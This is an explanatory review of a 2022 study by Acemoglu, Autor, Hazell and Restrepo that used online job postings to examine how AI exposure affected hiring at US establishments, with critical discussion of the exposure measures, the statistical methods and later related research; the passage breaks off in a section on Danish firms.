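# "Artificial Intelligence and Jobs: Evidence from Online Vacancies" (Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo, 2022)

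## What did the study ask, and how did it measure AI with job postings?

In the 2010s, American companies began to use software that recognizes images, transcribes speech and makes predictions from large sets of data. Economists had little evidence on how many companies used it or how it affected hiring. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022) looked for that evidence in US online job postings from 2010 to 2018. They found that workplaces whose jobs included tasks suited to the AI of those years posted more openings for AI specialists and fewer other openings. They detected no effect on employment or wages across whole occupations and industries. The study period predates ChatGPT, released in late 2022, and the large language models behind it.

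When the article appeared, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jonathon Hazell at the London School of Economics and Pascual Restrepo at Boston University. The findings first appeared in December 2020 in *AI and Jobs*, a Princeton working paper (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2020). The four economists also issued the paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research. They submitted it to the *Journal of Labor Economics* on December 15, 2020, and the journal accepted it eleven months later and published it in April 2022. Acemoglu and Autor disclosed funding from Accenture, IBM and others, and Acemoglu also disclosed funding from Google.

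### Job ads as a trace of AI

Companies that start using AI rarely announce it in a form that researchers can count, and systematic data collection had barely started when the four economists began. In *AI and Jobs*, slides for a talk at MIT, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2021) said they instead measured AI from its "footprint" in posted jobs. They reasoned that a firm cannot run AI without people who understand it, so it has to recruit them, and its job ads list the skills it wants.

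Job postings can miss AI that an establishment buys from outside, as Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge. Their theoretical model assumes that AI software needs in-house staff in fixed proportion. But a hospital that buys a finished image-reading system from a vendor may never advertise for a machine learning engineer, and the method would then record no AI there. They expect such outsourcing to make their count too low and their estimates, if anything, too weak. Because of this gap, the word "adopt" in the published abstract needs to be read with caution. The 2020 abstract used the more literal phrase "expand AI hiring", though even that overstates the evidence, since postings show attempts to hire rather than completed hires.

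### The Burning Glass data

The postings came from Burning Glass Technologies, a company that gathered vacancies from roughly 40,000 company websites and online job boards. No single source supplied more than 5% of them. (Burning Glass announced a merger with a rival, Emsi, in 2021, and the combined company has been called Lightcast since 2022, according to its *History*.) Burning Glass's software removed duplicates, since employers often post one opening in several places, and extracted the occupation, employer, industry, location and required skills from the text of each ad. The study uses postings from 2007, for which coverage is thinner, and from January 2010 to October 2018.

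More than 95% of the ads have an occupation code, and the codes are detailed enough to separate pest control workers from home health aides and physics professors from other professors. Skills fall into several thousand standard fields. Locations are less precise, typically a city, so the authors could not distinguish between a firm's branches in the same city. They defined an establishment as all the postings of one firm in one commuting zone, a group of counties that are linked by commuting and approximate a local labor market. A bank's thirty branches around Chicago would therefore count as one establishment.

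Acemoglu and colleagues say the job postings cover 60–80% of all US vacancies, online and offline. The mix of occupations and industries in the postings is close to official figures, but the data have some weaknesses that matter for what follows.

A posting shows that an employer wants to hire, but the employer may fill the job, give up or hire someone without advertising. Postings also count new openings rather than total employment, so a restaurant that replaces its waiters every few months posts many ads while its headcount stays flat. Online ads overrepresent technical and professional jobs and underrepresent blue-collar and personal service work, a bias for which the study cites Carnevale, Jayasundera and Repnikov (2014), *Understanding Online Job Ads Data*. The skills data depend on what employers write in their ads. Work Shift's article *Job postings aren't jobs* mentions an analysis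 in which a typical ad ran to about 1,000 words, of which fewer than 200 arguably concerned skills. Some ads said almost nothing about skills, and if a firm hires a computer vision specialist through a two-line ad, the skills data won't show that it was hiring for AI.

From 2010 the Burning Glass totals move closely with the government's Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, but between 2015 and 2017 they turn down and the official series does not. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this to the survey counting jobs open on the last business day of a month, while Burning Glass counts new postings throughout the month. They adjusted for this difference, but the two series still diverge. The divergence matters because the study's final measurements come from 2016–18. A drop in coverage that affected all employers equally would cancel out in comparisons between establishments, but one that affected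 some kinds of employer more than others would not.

### What counts as an AI job

Under the study's narrow definition, a posting is an AI vacancy if it asks for at least one of 33 skills. These include machine learning, computer vision, speech recognition and neural networks, and tools such as Keras and XGBoost. The list also includes Word2vec and "AI chatbot", but not prompting or large language models. The broad definition counts postings that ask for any skill in Burning Glass's clusters for machine learning, AI, natural language processing and data science. Because the broad definition may include ordinary IT work, the authors rely on the narrow one and use the broad one as a check.

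Acemoglu and colleagues find that AI vacancies, on the narrow definition, rose from about 0.1% of all postings to 0.6%, with most of the increase coming after 2015. They describe a surge, but even after this roughly sixfold rise, AI vacancies were a small share of postings. Every industry had an increase, with the steepest in information, professional and business services, finance and manufacturing.

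The authors then excluded two of these sectors from the main analysis. In the official industry classification, they are sector 51, which includes much of the software business, and sector 54, which includes management consulting. Firms in sector 51 often sell AI products, and those in sector 54 often install AI for other businesses. A software company that recruits fifty machine learning engineers may be building a product to sell, so its hiring reveals little about how AI affects the work of its own accountants or clerks. The exclusion makes sense because the study is about users of AI, but it means the results don't cover the part of the economy where AI jobs were most concentrated.

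### Scoring occupations

Counts of AI vacancies show where AI specialists were in demand. To study whether AI affected other workers, the authors also needed to identify establishments with work that AI could do, regardless of whether those establishments later hired AI staff. For this, they used scores for occupations from three other research teams.

The first comes from Felten, Raj and Seamans (2019), in *The Occupational Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. It starts from nine areas in which AI had progressed since 2010, such as image recognition and language modeling (of the kind that existed before ChatGPT), as tracked by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform judged how relevant each area was to each of 52 human abilities, among them depth perception, number facility and written comprehension. The US Department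 of Labor's O\*NET database rates how important and how prevalent each ability is in each occupation, and those ratings serve as weights. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, give the arithmetic for a later version with ten areas:

score of an occupation = Σ (A × L × I) / Σ (L × I)

Here A is the summed relevance of the AI areas to one ability, L and I are that ability's prevalence and importance in the occupation, and the sums run over all 52 abilities. An occupation scores high if it relies on abilities in which AI has been making progress. By design, the score does not distinguish between AI replacing workers and AI helping them.

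This calculation relies on people's judgments about how areas of AI relate to human abilities. In an early draft, *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2017) used their own best estimates, with help from some computer science PhD students, and called the result rudimentary. The later version used crowd workers, a larger group but hardly a more expert one.

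Michael Webb's score, from a 2020 working paper, compares the text of AI patents with the job descriptions in O\*NET, so it doesn't rely on anyone's opinion. The patents state what an invention can do, and an occupation scores higher when more of its tasks overlap with them. Patents are a decent guide to what inventors were working on, but many patented inventions never reach a workplace.

The remaining measure is "suitability for machine learning", or SML. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, wrote a rubric of 23 statements about what makes an activity learnable by a machine, and crowd workers rated 2,069 work activities against it on a five-point scale. An occupation's score is the average across its activities. The hiring study uses a follow-up version from 2019. Concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest, at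 3.9, and massage therapists lowest, at 2.78. Most occupations have very similar scores because nearly every job mixes suitable and unsuitable work. The standard deviation is 0.11 points across occupations, compared with 0.31 across individual tasks. Ranking occupations by SML therefore relies on small differences in crowd ratings.

SML is also more forward-looking than the Felten and Webb scores, which are meant to capture what AI could already do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked what would be technically feasible in the near term, setting aside cost, law and culture. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore expected SML to explain less about 2010–18.

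The scores differ widely on some of the most common jobs in the country. Office and administrative work scores high on the Felten measure and on SML, but very low on Webb's measure. Sales work scores high on SML and very low on Webb's measure, while professional jobs score high on Felten's and low on SML. Webb's score rises with an occupation's wage, whereas SML has no systematic relation to pay. Acemoglu and colleagues take these differences as a sign that each score captures a separate aspect of AI, so it would be reassuring if results based on different scores agreed. That interpretation is reasonable up to a point, but the scores for sales work conflict too much to all be right.

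*Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) gives some idea of how much the three measures differ. It studies exposure to generative AI, which came after the period in question, and reports the rank correlation of its own index with older ones, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. The correlation is 0.80 with a 2021 version of the Felten score, 0.31 with Webb's and 0.21 with SML. Such different correlations indicate that the three do not all measure the same thing.

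### From occupations to establishments

An establishment's AI exposure is the average score of the occupations it was recruiting for in 2010–12, weighted by how many ads it placed for each:

exposure of establishment *e* = Σ (share of *e*'s 2010–12 postings in occupation *o* × AI score of *o*)

The sum runs over 815 detailed occupations. In an invented example, an establishment placed 60% of its early ads for accountants, who score 1.0, and 40% for cleaners, who score −0.5. Its exposure is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.4. The authors then divide exposure by its standard deviation across establishments. If that were 0.5 (also invented), this establishment's standardized exposure would be 0.8. In the real data, one standard deviation is roughly the gap between the average establishment in finance and the average one in mining and oil extraction.

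The study measures each establishment's exposure to AI from the jobs it advertised in 2010–12, before AI hiring took off, so later decisions to adopt AI and reorganize staff cannot affect the measure. The drawback is that job ads stand in for the workforce. In the paper's theory, exposure is the share of existing work that AI can do, but ads overrepresent jobs with high turnover. A firm whose accountants stay for twenty years and whose cleaners leave every year would appear, from its ads, to employ mostly cleaners.

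With these pieces the authors ran one basic regression, a statistical comparison across roughly a million establishments:

ΔY = β × exposure + controls + error

ΔY is the change in an outcome at an establishment between 2010–12 and 2016–18. The outcomes are the establishment's AI vacancies, the skills it asks for in other ads, and its non-AI hiring, measured by the number of ads that list none of the AI skills. Some versions of the regression compare only establishments in the same industry and commuting zone that belong to firms of similar size. The most demanding versions add firm fixed effects, so they compare only establishments of the same firm, such as one insurer's offices in Hartford and Omaha. Establishments with more ads in 2010–12 get more weight.

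The coefficient β is the difference in growth associated with one extra standard deviation of exposure. Suppose β were −5 for non-AI hiring, with growth in percent. An establishment one standard deviation more exposed than an otherwise similar one would then have seen its non-AI postings grow about 5 percentage points less, though postings might have grown at both. Because exposure was not random, β would also reflect anything else that held back hiring at office-heavy workplaces in those years, unless the controls accounted for it.

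One technical choice affects how literally to take the percentages. Economists usually measure growth by the change in a logarithm, but the logarithm of zero does not exist, and a great many establishments posted no AI jobs at all. The authors used the inverse hyperbolic sine instead:

ln(*x* + √(*x*² + 1))

This function equals zero when *x* is zero and behaves like a logarithm when *x* is large. A rise from 100 postings to 110 registers as 0.095, as it would in logs, or roughly 10% growth. The approximation fails for small values, although a footnote in the article says it holds for them. Going from no AI postings to one registers as 0.88, or "88%", even though percentage growth from zero is undefined. This hardly matters for non-AI hiring, where large establishments post hundreds of ads. For AI vacancies, the estimated percentages are better read as an index of how much AI recruitment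 picked up.

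## What did establishments suited to AI do?

Establishments with higher AI exposure in 2010–12 later had faster growth in AI vacancies and slower growth in other hiring. They also changed more of the skills they asked for in ordinary job ads. These results concern AI from before large language models.

The table gives the main estimates from Acemoglu and colleagues, in percent, for one extra standard deviation of exposure. Standard errors, which measure statistical uncertainty, are in parentheses. By convention, an estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least about twice its standard error.

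| Growth in | Exposure measure | No controls | Same industry | Same firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vacancies | Felten | 15.96 (1.73) | 9.19 (1.21) | 16.53 (1.89) |
| AI vacancies | Webb | 6.59 (1.13) | 3.21 (0.81) | 5.91 (1.27) |
| AI vacancies | SML | 3.76 (1.19) | −2.21 (0.96) | −3.04 (1.38) |
| Non-AI hiring | Felten | −13.80 (4.22) | −11.90 (4.08) | −4.81 (1.44) |
| Non-AI hiring | Webb | −17.24 (3.72) | −6.73 (3.01) | −2.22 (0.93) |
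| Non-AI hiring | SML | 7.02 (3.13) | 2.05 (2.92) | 0.95 (1.16) |

The notes under the article's tables swap the Webb and SML labels. The panel headings are more reliable because they match the text.

### AI vacancies

On the Felten measure, an establishment one standard deviation more exposed than another had about 16% more growth in AI vacancies. The gap shrinks to about 9% among establishments in the same detailed industry, because part of the difference came from some industries, such as finance, recruiting more AI staff than others. It returns to about 16% among establishments of the same firm, so it can't be explained by some companies having technology-minded managers who recruit AI specialists everywhere. But a company may still put its AI team at headquarters, next to its analysts and managers, whether or not AI can do the analysts' work.

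The result holds under several changes of method. The estimate is 23.32 (2.33) when exposure is measured from 2007 job ads, for the roughly 100,000 establishments that had any, and 20.05 (1.77) with the broad definition of AI vacancies. The authors also controlled for exposure to ordinary software, using a second score that Webb built from software patents. The Felten estimate barely changed, rising from 15.96 to 16.28, so the Felten measure does not seem to be a proxy for general computerization.

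The results are weaker for the Webb measure. Some specifications control for the share of an establishment's early ads that were for sales and administrative jobs, two groups in decline for reasons that predate AI. With that control and the industry controls, the Webb estimate drops to 0.42 (0.82), which is indistinguishable from zero. The SML estimate changes sign across specifications. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this to sales and administrative jobs, which score high on SML even though establishments with many of them recruited few AI specialists.

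Even the Felten measure explains little of the variation in AI hiring. With no controls, it accounts for 2.6% of the variation between establishments in AI vacancy growth, while the full list of an establishment's occupations accounts for about 11%. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the measure captures roughly a quarter of what occupations can explain. But within industries or within firms, it accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation, while the occupation list still accounts for 6% within industries and 15% within firms. So an establishment's mix of jobs did help predict whether it would recruit AI staff, but mostly for reasons that the Felten measure misses. The published abstract attributes the rise in AI vacancies to establishments whose tasks suited AI, and these figures support only a modest version of that claim.

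### Skills in other job ads

If AI took over some tasks, ads for other jobs should stop mentioning the skills for those tasks and perhaps start mentioning new ones. To check, the authors counted how often each skill appeared per non-AI ad at the start and end of the period. They added up the declines to measure old skills dropping out, and the increases to measure new skills coming in. In an invented example, an insurer mentions data entry in 40% of its ads in 2010 and 10% in 2018, which adds 0.3 to its total for declines. If mentions of database software rise from 10% to 30%, that adds 0.2 to its total for increases. (The printed formula sums over all skills before separating gains from losses, which would cancel one against the other. The surrounding text describes two separate totals.)

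Establishments with one standard deviation higher Felten exposure dropped 0.83 (0.09) more skill mentions per ad, compared with an average of 4.70, and added 0.95 (0.08) more, compared with an average of 6.30. Both changes were concentrated in the same fields, including engineering, finance, marketing and information technology.

Among establishments of the same firm, the figure for lost skills is still 0.50 (0.05), but the figure for new skills falls to 0.02 (0.04), effectively zero. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that firms may add new skills throughout the company or at headquarters. Firms with many office jobs may also have been rewriting all their ads for reasons unrelated to AI.

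The SML results make explanations of this sort hard to dismiss. Among establishments in the same industry, higher SML exposure was associated with less growth in AI vacancies, but also with more lost skills (0.32, standard error 0.07) and more new ones. Because skills turned over faster even where AI hiring grew less, skill turnover is weak evidence of AI at work.

### Why AI could raise or lower other hiring

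An establishment that gives some tasks to software needs fewer people for those tasks. Economists call this the displacement effect. But the software also lowers costs, so the establishment can cut prices, sell more and hire people for the remaining tasks, which is the productivity effect. The authors' model combines the two in one equation:

change in non-AI employment = (−1 + (ε × ρ − 1) × π) × exposure

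Exposure is the share of the establishment's work that AI can newly do. The demand elasticity ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. The pass-through rate ρ is the percentage by which the price falls when costs fall by 1%. The term π is the proportional cost saving on the tasks AI takes over. The −1 represents displacement, and the term after it represents the productivity effect.

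Suppose AI can do 10% of the work at a hypothetical claims-processing office, with a demand elasticity of 3 and full pass-through (ρ = 1). If AI does those tasks 20% more cheaply, unit cost and price both fall by 2%, and the office sells 6% more. Total spending on production therefore grows by about 4%, and so does demand for the work that people still do. That offsets only part of the 10% of tasks that people lose, so employment falls by 6%. If AI does the tasks 60% more cheaply, demand for the remaining work grows by 12% and employment rises by 2%. Employment stays the same if the saving is 50%.

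Employment therefore rises only if the productivity term is greater than 1. (The article gives the threshold as −1, which is evidently a slip.) If the office kept most of the saving as profit, so that pass-through was below one third, employment would fall however large the cost saving.

The equation assumes that software and people are perfect substitutes within a task. If AI instead made people more productive at the exposed tasks, an establishment might hire more of them. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore treat a fall in hiring as evidence against both strong complementarity and large cost savings. This inference depends only on the direction of the effect. Readers cannot calculate the size of the cost saving from an estimate of −13.80, because the equation measures exposure as a share of work, whereas the Felten, Webb and SML scores are indexes without that unit.

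### Non-AI hiring

Establishments one standard deviation more exposed to AI on the Felten measure had about 14% less growth in non-AI vacancies. The estimate changes little among establishments in the same industry (−11.90) but shrinks to −4.81 among establishments of the same firm. Controlling for sales and administrative jobs barely changes either estimate.

I would put more weight on the 5% figure than on the 12% figure. The 12% figure includes differences between companies, so a bank that was shrinking after the financial crisis would push it up whether or not it used AI. The 5% figure excludes those differences, though it also misses any cuts that a company made at all its offices at once.

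Webb's measure gives negative estimates in seven of eight specifications, but the eight estimates range from −18.21 to 1.51. SML gives positive estimates in six of the eight and a significant decline in only one.

To estimate what the 14% drop in postings meant for employment, the authors assumed that 40% of workers leave each year, the national rate in 2018, and that employers fill a fixed share of their vacancies. They combined these assumptions with each establishment's postings to estimate its workforce in 2018. One extra standard deviation of exposure is then associated with 7.24% lower growth in non-AI employment. The authors call this sizable but plausible and don't comment on its standard error of 4.66, which makes it insignificant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 16% to a rise of about 2%. The same-firm estimate is more precise, at −4.86% with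 a standard error of 1.39. Both estimates apply the same departure rate to accounting offices and restaurants, which can't be right, and exposed establishments probably have more of the jobs that people keep for years.

### Did the decline come at the right time?

Since AI vacancies took off only around 2015, any fall in non-AI hiring that AI caused should also have come late. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore compare 2010–12 with 2013–15, and then 2013–15 with 2016–18. With no controls, the Felten estimate is −1.86 (4.77) for the first comparison and −11.94 (3.80) for the second.

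The first estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizable early decline, so the break between the two intervals may be less clean than it looks. The two estimates add up to the full-period estimate, so the uncertainty of the gap between them can be calculated from the published standard errors. The gap is about 10 points with a standard error of about 7.5, so it could be chance. The same-firm estimates are much more convincing. They are 0.39 (standard error 1.11) in the first interval and −5.21 (1.02) in the second, a gap of 5.6 points with a standard error of about 1.6. I think this is the study's best evidence that the decline had something to do with AI.

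The results using Webb's measure fit this explanation less well because, with no controls, more exposed establishments already had lower growth in the first interval (−7.51, standard error 3.38), before AI hiring took off.

The second interval also overlaps with the 2015–17 dip in the Burning Glass totals, which the official survey does not show. If that dip was deepest among office-heavy employers, the data would show a decline with this timing. Comparing exposed and unexposed offices within the same firm partly guards against this problem, because losing all of a company's ads would affect both alike.

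### The problem of zeros

Most of these growth rates depend on the inverse hyperbolic sine. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, show that effects estimated this way are not percentages when the outcome can move between zero and a positive number. The estimates change with the units of the data, such as dollars or cents, whereas a percentage would not. For example, if an establishment goes from no AI ads to three over three years, its measured growth is 182% when the ads are counted as a total of three, but 88% when they are counted as one ad a year.

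The outcome's unit of measurement determines how much a move away from zero counts. Chen and Roth prove that if a treatment changes how many observations are at zero, rescaling the outcome can produce an estimated effect of any size. When they reran the analyses in ten articles from the *American Economic Review* with the outcome multiplied by 100, the estimated effect changed by more than 100% in five of them. They did not examine the AI hiring study, but it has the features they warn about.

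The criticism weakens the 16% estimate for AI vacancies more than it weakens the finding that exposed establishments recruited more AI staff. Acemoglu et al. also ran a check that avoids the transformation, using the change in AI vacancies as a share of all the establishment's vacancies. The estimate in the appendix table is 0.18 (0.02), with the outcome already multiplied by 100, so one standard deviation of exposure raised this share by 0.18 percentage points. The article reports the increase as "19 percentage point[s]", which is not believable because AI ads were under 1% of all postings.

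That difference is still substantial, since AI vacancies reached only about 0.6% of all US postings. The AI share can also rise because other ads fall, but a 5% drop in other ads would raise a share of 0.6% only to about 0.63%. The check therefore supports the direction of the result. It also supports the result for the Webb measure, whose estimates are positive and significant in every version.

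Zeros affect non-AI hiring differently. The approximation works for large establishments only while they keep posting, and about two thirds of the establishments in the regression posted nothing in 2016–18. An establishment that went from 100 ads to none would register as a fall of 530%. It may have closed, stopped recruiting or dropped out of the Burning Glass data, and the authors could not tell which.

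Among establishments that still posted vacancies in 2016–18, the estimate was −8.38 (3.46) within industries and −3.56 (1.86) within firms. The article describes both as significant at the 5% level, but the second falls just short. That narrow miss matters less than the size of the estimates, which shrink by roughly a quarter to a third. Some of the measured decline therefore came from establishments that disappeared from the data. If AI drove any of them to close, leaving them out understates its effect.

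### Was AI the cause?

A causal interpretation is supported by the comparisons within firms, their timing and the software control, which barely changes the Felten estimate for non-AI hiring (−14.62 with the control, −13.80 without). But exposure to AI was not random, and other changes that slowed office hiring after 2013, such as moving back-office work abroad, could produce the same pattern.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears in the main tables. Changes that affect accountants will affect any two offices that employ many of them, even if the offices belong to different firms, and ordinary standard errors ignore this. Acemoglu et al. recalculated the standard errors with a method that accounts for it and wrote that they "change little", which is true for the estimate with no controls. With industry controls, however, the standard error rises from 4.08 to 6.15, and the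 Felten estimate of −11.90 is no longer significant at the 5% level. When the comparison is within firms, the standard error rises from 1.44 to 2.40, which leaves the estimate of −4.81 right at the threshold for significance.

The choice of weights also matters. The main results give more weight to establishments that posted many ads in 2010–12. Some of these were probably posting unusually many and would have posted fewer later anyway. When the authors instead weighted by average postings across the early and late years, the Felten estimate with industry controls shrank to −4.89 (2.22), while the same-firm estimate barely changed, at −4.08 (1.17).

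In their 2020 draft, Acemoglu and colleagues explained that they put less emphasis on SML because it did not strongly predict AI adoption. This rule is defensible, since a measure that can't predict where AI hiring happened is unlikely to reveal its consequences. But it means that the three measures are not independent tests, and the rule also counts against Webb's measure. With controls for industry and for sales and administrative jobs, Webb exposure does not predict AI vacancies, yet it still predicts 8.30% (3.70) less growth in non-AI hiring. It is hard to see how AI could explain slower growth that is unrelated to AI recruitment, unless the establishments bought their AI from outside.

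According to the published abstract, exposed establishments reduced other hiring "as" they adopted AI. The regressions show separately that more exposed establishments posted, on average, more AI ads and fewer other ads, but they do not show that the same establishments did both. When the authors compared growth in AI vacancies directly with growth in non-AI vacancies, they found a strong positive relationship, even within firms. They attribute this to expanding establishments recruiting more workers of every kind, including AI specialists, which would hide any jobs that AI displaces. That may well be right, and it is why they used exposure rather than actual AI hiring. But the negative effect appears only when exposure scores are used, so its credibility depends on how well those scores separate AI from other changes in office work.

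## Why did no effect appear across whole occupations and industries?

If AI reduced hiring at exposed establishments, employment might also have fallen in exposed industries and occupations. Acemoglu and colleagues detected no such fall between 2010 and 2018, before large language models came into use. They used government statistics, which count workers rather than job ads.

For industries, "Artificial Intelligence and Jobs" examines employment in about 11,000 combinations of a broad sector and a commuting zone, such as finance around Hartford. It scores each combination's exposure to AI by the occupations in its 2010–12 job ads and controls for the general growth of each sector and zone. For occupations, it compares employment and hourly wages across roughly 700 detailed occupations, but only within the same family, so accountants are compared with loan officers but not with nurses. Both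 analyses leave out sectors 51 and 54, as the main analysis does.

The table gives the estimates for the AI period, in percentage points of growth per year for one extra standard deviation of exposure, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Yearly growth in | Felten | Webb | SML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry employment, 2010–16 | −0.05 (0.08) | 0.11 (0.09) | −0.01 (0.08) |
| Occupation employment, 2010–18 | 0.51 (0.35) | −0.17 (0.29) | −0.37 (0.25) |
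| Occupation wages, 2010–18 | −0.17 (0.06) | −0.02 (0.04) | 0.04 (0.05) |

The Felten estimate for industries amounts to a fall of about 0.3% over six years, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 1.2% to a rise of 0.6%. This estimate is precise, but it misses much of the period in which other hiring slowed at exposed establishments. The industry series stops in 2016 because the government withheld more of the local figures from 2017 on.

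In the occupation data, which run to 2018, the Felten estimate for employment is positive, at about 4% over eight years, with a confidence interval from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 10%. Large losses in exposed occupations therefore look unlikely. But exposed occupations were already growing faster in 2007–10, by 0.86 points a year (standard error 0.32), which Acemoglu and colleagues attribute to growth in IT-related occupations or to chance. If that trend continued, it could hide a small negative effect of AI.

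### The exception in the wage results

Acemoglu and colleagues write in the article that occupations more exposed to AI showed no difference in wage growth after 2010. Their table contradicts this for the Felten measure, where the estimate is −0.17, nearly three times its standard error. Over eight years, that is about 1.4% less wage growth for each extra standard deviation of exposure. In their 2021 slides, they mark this estimate with three stars, which usually means significance at the 1% level, although they summarize the results as "no discernible relationship" with employment or wages.

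The negative Felten wage estimate may be a chance result. The full table contains 27 estimates, and if AI had no effect on any of the outcomes, there would still be about a one-in-eight chance of at least one estimate this far from zero, assuming the estimates are independent. The Webb and SML measures show no similar decline. The Felten wage estimates for 2004–07 and 2007–10 are close to zero, but their standard errors are about three times as large as the later estimate's, so wages in these occupations could already have been falling.

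Still, the article should have mentioned that wages fell slightly while employment did not. Weaker demand could explain this. People trained as accountants mostly stay accountants, so their pay could fall before their number does. The result could also mean that exposed occupations hired more junior staff, which lowers typical pay without anyone earning less.

### A gap between establishments is not a fall in total jobs

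The establishment results compare more exposed workplaces with less exposed ones, so they cannot show what happened to total job postings. Suppose two shops would each have posted 100 jobs without AI. If the exposed shop posts seven fewer and a less exposed rival, which now finds it easier to recruit, posts seven more, the gap between them is fourteen but the total is still 200. If the exposed shop instead posts fourteen fewer and its rival changes nothing, the gap is the same but the total falls by fourteen.

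Comparing an exposed shop with its rival can also hide job losses. If the exposed shop uses AI to undercut the rival, both may cut jobs, and the comparison will miss the losses they share. Acemoglu and colleagues note that their estimate is relative and "does not imply an aggregate reduction in total hiring".

The regressions for industries and occupations also measure only relative effects. They compare employment growth in those more exposed to AI with growth in those less exposed, so they would not detect an effect that raised or lowered employment equally in all of them.

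### How small was the effect?

In a footnote, Acemoglu and colleagues estimate how much AI might have reduced non-AI hiring across a whole sector. They divide the same-firm estimate for non-AI hiring (4.81) by the one for AI vacancies (16.53) and get about 0.3, so a 10% increase in AI activity would go with a 3% decrease in other hiring.

In finance, AI vacancies grew by 218 log points between 2010 and 2018. A log point is a hundredth of a unit of natural logarithm. For small changes it is close to 1%, but 218 log points means that AI vacancies multiplied almost ninefold. Applying the elasticity to all of that growth would imply an enormous loss of other hiring. The authors apply it only to the 1.6% of the growth that they attribute to AI taking over tasks, because exposure explains 1.6% of the variation in AI vacancy growth between establishments:

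218 × 0.016 × 0.29 ≈ 1.0

Non-AI hiring in finance would therefore have been about 1% lower over eight years. The same calculation for manufacturing, where AI vacancies grew by 198 log points, gives a reduction of 0.92%. Effects of this size would be very hard to detect in the industry data because they amount to little more than 0.1 percentage points a year, which is within the industry estimate's margin of error. The effects are also almost equal in the two sectors, and a comparison between industries can only detect differences between them.

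Acemoglu and colleagues caution that the 1.6% may be too high or too low, because the calculation ignores spillovers between establishments and general equilibrium effects (changes in wages and prices across the economy). They also take the positive link between AI hiring and other hiring as a sign that most AI activity had causes other than the mix of tasks.

The 1.6% figure is the weakest part of the calculation. It is a share of the differences between establishments, and the share of growth over time that came from AI taking over tasks may not be the same. It also varies so much with the controls that the loss in finance could be anywhere from more than 1.5% to almost nothing. The elasticity is uncertain too, because the problem of zeros affects the estimate for AI vacancies. The calculation makes it plausible that the effect was too small to detect, but it cannot establish how large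 the effect was.

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that AI technologies were still "in their infancy" and had reached only a limited part of the economy. Later survey evidence fits this. Only 2.9% to 4.6% of firms used AI in production in the 2019, 2022 and 2023 rounds of a US Census Bureau survey, according to the slides *Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026). Those firms employed 13% to 21% of workers, however, so AI was less marginal than the share of firms suggests. Among the firms using AI, 83% said it had not changed the size of their workforce, 10% said their workforce had grown and 6% said it had shrunk.

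The article also considers another explanation, that AI created new tasks for people as fast as it took over old ones. The authors reject it because non-AI vacancies fell at exposed establishments, and they would have stayed the same if new tasks had offset the lost ones. This argument works only if the new tasks appear at the same establishments as the lost ones. If an insurer stops hiring claims clerks and a growing competitor hires them for other work, tasks may balance across the industry even though the insurer advertises fewer jobs.

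### Growth at firms that adopt AI

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, offer evidence for such an offset. They used online résumés and job postings for publicly traded US companies, mainly from 2014 to 2023, a period mostly before generative AI. From the résumés of staff who build AI systems, they extracted more than a million descriptions of what companies used AI for and matched them by meaning to about 20,000 work tasks. Exposure therefore depends on how each employer uses AI. An accountant at JPMorgan can have a different score from one at Walmart, whereas the 2022 study gives all accountants the same score.

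Companies that adopt AI tend to be larger and more profitable, which would distort a simple comparison with other companies. The authors therefore used data on where each company had recruited graduates in 2005–09. State Street, a Boston bank, recruited heavily from New England universities, while its competitor BNY Mellon recruited more in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey. If one group of universities later produced more AI specialists, the bank that had recruited there could adopt AI more cheaply, for reasons that had little to do with its own prospects.

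Hampole and colleagues found three effects over five years, each for one standard deviation of the relevant measure:

- An occupation whose tasks were more exposed on average lost about 14.5% of its share of employment within the firm.
- An occupation whose exposure was concentrated in a few tasks gained about 7.5%, because people could move their effort to the remaining tasks. Software that files expense reports, for example, leaves an office worker more time for everything else.
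- A firm that used AI more intensively grew its total employment by 6.8 percentage points more.

Highly exposed occupations tend to be in firms that adopt AI and grow, so the gains from that growth largely cancel the losses from exposure. Across the middle 60% of the pay distribution, the net effect was close to zero. Business and financial occupations still fell by 2.2%. Food preparation and serving fell by 4.6%, even though AI could do little of that work, because restaurants rarely adopt AI and grew more slowly than firms that did.

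Hampole and colleagues offer this as an explanation of the 2022 result, and it is a good one for occupations. Accountants can become a smaller share of the workforce at each company that adopts AI while the companies that employ many accountants expand. But the estimates cannot show whether AI changed the total number of jobs, because the method removes growth common to all occupations and so forces the gains and losses to sum to zero. The study also leaves out private companies.

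Their account only partly fits the 2022 establishment results. It is compatible with the decline among establishments of the same firm, but less compatible with the larger decline among establishments in the same industry, a comparison that also includes differences between companies. If exposed companies adopted AI and expanded, the decline should have been smaller in that comparison. Many exposed establishments may never have adopted AI, but then AI is a less likely cause of their slower hiring.

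### Denmark after ChatGPT

In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a study from Denmark's central bank, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) describe a different kind of offset in the period of generative AI. They linked an official survey of companies' technology use to monthly records of every wage payment in the country. They estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021–22 and measured how far its employment later departed from that trend. They then compared firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms in the same industry that reported no use.

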